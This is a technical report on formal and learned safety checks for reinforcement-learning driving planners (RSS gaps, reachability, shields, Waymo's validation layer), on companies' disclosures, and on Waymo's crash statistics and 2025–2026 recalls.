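| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) | follower's braking distance from 26 m/s | 84.5 m |
| − v_f² / (2·b_max) | leader's braking distance | −39.1 m |
| Required gap | | about 58 m |

The 58 metres is a gap of 2.3 seconds. An IDM driver with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a minimum distance of 2 metres would leave only 39.5 metres. Most of the 58 metres comes from the assumption that the leader brakes twice as hard as the follower. If the follower also brakes at 8 m/s², 16 metres are enough.

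When the gap becomes too small, the follower may accelerate by up to 2 m/s² during its response time, but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that the follower never hits the leader uses induction. If the gap was safe until now, this response prevents a collision, and once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it becomes too small. With several vehicles nearby, the layer calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

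*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the rules for movement along the lane, built with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model, which reduces the risk of a programming error in implementing a correct formula.

### A distance check on a simulated highway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a similar distance check in CARLA. The ego vehicle could drive at up to 10 m/s and had to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind in its own lane and the next lane. If it was too close to the car ahead, for example, it could only slow down or change lanes.

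In the harder tests, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way over when the ego vehicle came near. The probability was one in nine for aggressive drivers, one in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones. The table shows the share of drives without a collision on a two-lane road, and the share in which the car reached its exit in a separate test without forced lane changes:

| Method | No collision, normal traffic | No collision, forced lane changes | Reached the exit |
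|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| IDM takes over from unsafe actions | 89.1% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| Best action that passes the check | 100% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| Yan and colleagues' full system | 100% | 92.9% | 80.2% |

Restricting the car to actions that passed the check eliminated collisions in normal traffic. With forced lane changes, the same method led to a collision in 62 per cent of drives, probably because the safe distance allows for a neighbouring car that brakes hard but not for one that suddenly moves sideways.

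The full system combines up to 11 networks, each trained with a different set of permitted actions. When the check blocks one network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses instead. On a three-lane road, this system had no collisions in normal traffic but still had a collision rate of 13.4 per cent with forced lane changes.

The plain DQN is a weak baseline because it crashed in almost every drive. A policy like Gigaflow's would leave a check far fewer collisions to prevent. Avoiding collisions is also not enough. When IDM took over from unsafe actions, 97.8 per cent of the exit drives were collision-free, but the car almost never reached the exit.

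### Reachability checks

A reachability check accepts an action only if the ego vehicle can stay clear of every position a nearby visible road user could reach within set limits on acceleration and steering. The planner by Nyberg and colleagues treats hidden road users in much the same way.

A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² will travel between 11 and 16.5 metres in the next second, and between 14 and 36 metres in the next two. The range of possible positions grows from 5.5 to 22 metres, before allowing for any lane change. A check that covered every position other cars could reach within five seconds would forbid almost every action in dense traffic.

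The check therefore combines a short first action with a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still off the road. If both are safe, the car carries out the first action and stores the fallback. If no new action passes the check at the next step, the car carries out the stored fallback. This means that a car that starts with a safe fallback always has one, as long as the limits hold.

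Calculating the exact set of reachable positions is often too slow. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one widely used method becomes infeasible with more than four state variables, and two cars in a single lane need four: a position and a speed for each. Faster methods calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. This keeps the check safe but makes it reject some harmless actions.

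There is little driving evidence on this question. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) shows a simulated car entering a main road and changing lanes. Reinforcement learning helped plan the manoeuvre, and a reachable set limited where the car could go. The path stayed inside the set for all 48 steps shown and the car did not collide, but one lane change cannot show how often the method would fail.

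### Shields from a formal model

A shield is a check that a program derives from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues treat deriving it as a game between the car and its surroundings. The program first marks every state that breaks the rule, such as a collision. It then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the car into a marked state, whatever the car does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

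This lets the shield intervene well before the danger is visible. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a cliff and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so at 38 metres from the edge it can no longer stop in time, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield has to make the car brake while it is still at least 40 metres away.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) tested a safety shield on two cars approaching a junction without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The other car could brake or accelerate however the model allowed, and information about it arrived late, so the shield had to account for everywhere it might have gone in the meantime. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. With decisions every half second, the shield prevented a collision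 in every dangerous situation tested.

Those steps give about 1.1 million combinations of distances and speeds for two cars. A third car would raise the number to about 1.2 billion, so shields of this kind suit a single junction better than a busy road. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) covers delay-resistant shields in CARLA and a shield for automated valet parking. It describes its work as the first use of shielding to avoid collisions in realistic driving simulators.

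Learned estimates can replace the exhaustive calculation, but then safety is no longer proven. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a network to predict the safety of whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. In LogiCity, a simplified city simulator, this led to considerably fewer violations than shielding single actions or penalising unsafe ones. The paper leaves tests in more realistic simulators such as CARLA to future work.

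### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's company blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate safety check in Waymo's own cars. According to the post, an independent onboard layer checks every trajectory the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

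Waymo says this layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it differs from a fixed formula like the RSS distance. Waymo does not specify which parts of the check are fixed and which are learned. A proof about a fixed limit would not cover a learned judgement, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

A learned safety check is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one in 100 of these. If the errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a million hours. But if half of the dangerous proposals come from a blind spot both systems share, one gets through about every 20,000 hours. Running the check as separate software is not enough to make its errors independent of the planner's, especially if both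 systems learned from the same recordings or simulator.

### What a guarantee covers

A proof applies only if the car detects what the check relies on. Hoel and colleagues assumed that the car measured every vehicle within 100 metres exactly, and Yan and colleagues took all positions directly from the simulator. On a real road, the sensors might measure a 55-metre gap as 60 metres, and the check would accept it even though the rule requires 58. Requiring a measured gap of 63 metres solves this problem if the error never exceeds 5 metres, but no margin helps if the sensors miss a motorcyclist. Krasowski and colleagues therefore argue that perception also needs verification.

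Other road users must also stay within the assumed limits. In the 58-metre example, suppose the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the leader at about 8 m/s. If the leader instead crashes into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the same follower hits the leader at about 18 m/s. But a broken assumption does not always cause a crash. A follower that brakes at 8 m/s² would stop in 55 metres and avoid both collisions.

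Setting the leader's braking limit much higher would cover more cases but make the car very cautious. With no limit, the required gap would be 97 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

Some checks rely on much narrower assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) masks actions based on predictions of what other road users will do. To save computation, it assumes that each road user carries out a single manoeuvre within the horizon, and suggests considering only the most probable manoeuvre. The mask could therefore allow a merge that is safe if the driver behind keeps a steady speed but causes a crash if that driver accelerates.

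The guarantee also requires that a safe action remains. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the only way to avoid such situations would be to stay in the car park. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. A program must still choose an action when none is safe. In the check used by Yan and colleagues, if the car is too close to all four neighbours, the list of safe actions contains only holding its speed, although the distance calculation does not show that this prevents a collision.

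### Why a narrower claim can still be useful

Critics could object that these conditions exclude many of the situations in which people die. Defenders of formal checks reply that proving safety by driving is impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and suggest that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts an old policy's accident rate may still leave out how people react to a new policy.

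Developers can retrain the policy without changing a safety check that does not depend on how the policy works. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, values RSS for breaking safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. After a collision, investigators can ask whether the gap was too short, the sensors were wrong or the car ahead braked harder than the rule assumed. With a neural network alone, they might learn only that it selected the wrong action.

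The assumptions are also easier to test than the overall accident rate. Lead vehicles that brake harder than 8 m/s² are probably far more common than fatal accidents, so a fleet could estimate how often they occur from much less driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that measure how well simulated driving agrees with it. Using such monitors on real roads would show how often the proof's conditions fail, though only for conditions that someone has written down.

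## What is known about their use on public roads?

Self-driving car companies publish far less about their planners than academic researchers do. Several have disclosed that they use reinforcement learning, and Motional has tested Monte Carlo Tree Search in a car on the road. A company can use either method to train its software, to choose actions on board or to check those choices, and evidence of one use is not evidence of the others. For example, a network trained by reinforcement learning may drive without any search. In the table, a dash means the cited documents are inconclusive.

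| Company | Training | Choice on board | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | closed-loop simulation, which Waymo links to RL | – | AI-based validation layer |
| Tesla | imitation, with an RL stage | neural network; search in 2021 | human driver supervises |
| Xiaomi | deep RL with self-play | trained policy | – |
| PlusAI | human driving and self-play RL | several candidate trajectories | separate safety layer |
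| Motional | human driving, for the network that picks the final path | MCTS, 400 simulations | – |
| Huawei | imitation, then RL | trained network | – |
| Mobileye | – | – | RSS rules, proposed in 2017 |

Mobileye proposed its RSS rules as a check that works with any planner, so the rules do not show whether its own cars use deep RL or tree search.

### What the companies have disclosed

In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning. The post does not specify which parts of the planner Waymo trained this way, when it began, or whether the planner uses tree search. Researchers at Waymo and Google had combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning by 2022, but publishing the method doesn't mean Waymo used it in its robotaxis.

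Waymo also runs an AI system called the Critic. It examines driving that has already happened, unlike the critic in PPO. It looks for faults such as traffic violations and uncomfortable braking in the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week, and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases.

Xiaomi gives the clearest account of a policy that learned by deep RL and then drove a real car. According to *DriveZero*, a small fleet has used DriveRL in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road. Xiaomi trained this version on scenes from its own driving logs and with self-play. Self-play had brought little benefit on nuPlan, but Xiaomi's team reasons that real drivers respond to the car in ways that recorded and rule-based vehicles do not. On the road, separate modules detect objects, map the lanes and supply the route points. The deployment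 account includes a demonstration video but gives no figures for mileage, interventions or crashes, and it does not mention test-time search.

PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, uses self-play mainly to create difficult traffic. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated drivers that learn by interacting with one another on motorways. Once they drive naturally, engineers give them conflicting goals, such as telling 60 per cent of them to change lane at the same moment. The company's driving system, SuperDrive, learns from the resulting merges and near misses and from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. In the lorry, SuperDrive generates several candidate trajectories, and a safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions. PlusAI claims that SuperDrive's safety is "moving beyond human capability" but gives no crash data to support this.

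Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) controls the car while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. The 2026 release notes for version 14.3, which Electrek published, also list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training, so that stage must have existed before version 14.3.

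According to the notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla used the RL stage to train the network on harder examples involving small animals, with extra rewards for acting early, and on difficult traffic-light cases from its customers' cars. This resembles the selection of hard cases in Waymo's 2022 study, but the notes include no figures for either use. The June notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) contain the same line about the RL stage.

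### Tesla's earlier use of search

Tesla used to describe its planner in more detail. *post Tesla AI day 2021* is a transcript of a talk in which Ashok Elluswamy, who led planning and control, presented a two-stage planner. A coarse search compared manoeuvres, and a continuous optimiser then turned the best one into a smooth path. In one example, the car had to change lanes twice before a left turn. Changing lanes early required harsh braking, while changing late risked missing the turn. The planner ran thousands of such searches in a very short time and planned 10 seconds ahead.

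Tesla ran the same planner for every relevant vehicle nearby. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, the planner predicted that an oncoming driver might either give way or keep coming. The driver was approaching fast, so the Tesla began to pull over. When the driver gave way, the Tesla changed its plan and drove on.

Elluswamy showed MCTS only on a toy parking problem. The baseline was A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that explores the most promising positions first:

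| Search | Nodes examined |
|---|---|
| A*, guided by straight-line distance | 400,000 |
| A*, also guided by a navigation route | 22,000 |
| MCTS, guided by a neural network | 288 |

The last search needed about 1/76 as many nodes as the second. However, Tesla changed the search algorithm and added the network at the same time, and the example involved a single parking space. Elluswamy said that Tesla was still working on such networks, so the demonstration does not show that MCTS ever controlled customers' cars.

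*Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), a set of notes that appears to follow Tesla's 2022 presentation, again describes a tree search. Its branches combine candidate trajectories with decisions about how to interact with other road users. A crowded scene could contain more than 20 road users and over 100 possible interactions.

Tesla later replaced its old code with an end-to-end network. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy says the modular approach was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla now attributes the car's path to a "continuous probabilistic optimization", a description too vague to show whether the system still uses any search.

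### From the simulator to the road

A policy trained in simulation can fail on the road because the real car perceives traffic imperfectly, responds late, moves differently from the simulated car, or meets people who react differently from the simulated ones.

Suppose an oncoming vehicle is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s, but the self-driving car measures its speed as 13 m/s. The vehicle will arrive in 4.0 seconds, but the planner calculates 4.6 seconds and so may start a turn that takes 4.3 seconds. To prepare DriveRL for such errors, Xiaomi mixes recorded outputs from its cars' perception software into the training data.

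Xiaomi's benchmark results suggest roughly how much imperfect perception lowers a planner's scores. Given exact positions, DriveRL scored 95.8 on NAVSIM and 55.6 on a harder version of it. The camera-based planner that learned to copy DriveRL scored 94.8 and 51.5. Some of this drop probably comes from imperfect copying, and neither benchmark tests a long drive in which errors can build up.

Delay matters even when perception is accurate, because both the software and the brakes take time to respond. Motional's car braked harshly about 12 times with a slower control program and about 7 times with a faster one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

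The simulated car may also grip the road too well. DriveRL's simulator uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one and assumes that the tyres do not slide. If a wet road reduces the available braking from 8 to 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies settings such as braking strength or sensor noise from one drive to the next, so that the policy is not trained around a single value. Xiaomi reports using extensive domain randomisation but does not list the settings it varies.

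Human reactions are the hardest part to reproduce. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, criticise simulators such as CARLA for the naive behaviour of their road users, as well as for images that look different from real ones. Like Dauner and colleagues, Xiaomi's team replayed human drivers' paths in nuPlan for *DriveZero*, and on two other test sets the drop in score among IDM vehicles was even larger:

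| Test set | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scenarios | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| Random scenarios | 94.0 | 75.9 |

Changing the traffic alone causes a drop of 17 to 18 points. The test makes the problem look larger than it would be for a real planner, because a replayed path cannot adapt to vehicles that behave differently from the recording.

A more direct test of transfer would be to run one policy through the same manoeuvres in a simulator and on a road, then compare the failure rates. Neither Xiaomi nor PlusAI reports such a comparison. Huawei's 200-kilometre road test was too short to confirm the gains its system had shown in simulation.

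### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of data on cars without a human driver comes from Waymo. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million miles. Its cars drove these miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The rates count all crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
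|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its own cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent.

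The choice of city affects the result even more. Waymo's injury rates were similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the rates for human drivers were 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo's rate was therefore 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix.

Waymo carried out this comparison using methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Older human-driven cars probably explain little of the gap. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

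The reduction varied widely by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. A likely reason for the difference is that a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, although these figures do not show which car hit the other.

### Why the crash rate does not rank planning methods

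Waymo's crash rate depends on more than its planner. Lidar and radar can detect people whom a tired driver would miss, and detailed maps show where junctions are. The car is designed to obey the speed limit, and it can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo also chooses where its service operates. A system like this with a mediocre planner might have fewer crashes than one with an excellent planner and poor sensors. The data also combine many software releases, so even a change in the rate over time would not show what caused it.

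To credit RL with part of the reduction, Waymo would have to run two versions of its system on similar roads, identical except that only one uses RL. Suppose that adding RL cut injury crashes by 20 per cent, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles, nearly twice the total in Waymo's comparison. Companies can learn more quickly from frequent events such as hard braking, but fewer hard brakings do not guarantee fewer serious crashes.

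Tesla's *Article 39* document reports major collision rates 40 to 69 per cent lower with its supervised driving system than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Because a person supervises the car, these rates measure the software and the driver together. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density across the fleet, and that drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions.

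### How many miles would a fatality comparison need?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of no fatal crash in *n* miles would be

P(0) = e^(−n / 100,000,000)

For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. The fleet therefore has to drive 100 million × ln 20, or about 300 million miles, without a single fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

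A car with half the target rate of fatal crashes would still have a 78 per cent chance of failing the test by having at least one in 300 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new areas.

Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles, that would only rule out rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which falls short of the target. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately on its Safety Impact page, and it agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

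Tesla reports 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries with no collisions due to the system's performance. By the same formula, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such collisions happen less often than about once every 264,000 miles when a test driver is ready to prevent them.

### Failures in rare situations

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. For example, Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out, which US drivers must not do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that some of the cars stopped for a bus but set off again while the signals were still on. Waymo told the regulator that it had updated all affected cars by 17 November 2025.

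The incidents continued after the software update, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining those in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier evaluation happened after the update. The query will assess whether the update was adequate and is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

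Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned road conditions. According to two NHTSA notices, the software could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and it could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo temporarily tightened its weather limits to address the first problem and restricted freeway driving to address the second.

Waymo's cars still had trouble with construction zones. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations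 of its self-driving cars after California ban* that the company then paused freeway driving throughout the United States.

Waymo filed two more recalls soon afterwards, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, while *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) cites a report of 3,871. In its August post, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its software must understand in context.

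Waymo's crash comparison would include these incidents only if they led to a collision, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. In one case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an evaluation.

The recall notices describe what the cars did, but they do not identify a failure of RL or tree search. In the school bus cases, the car had often stopped first, so it had probably detected the bus. It may then have misread the lights or the stop arm, or the planner may have chosen to go even though the car had read them correctly. The validation layer, which is supposed to check each trajectory against traffic laws, did not prevent the car from setting off.
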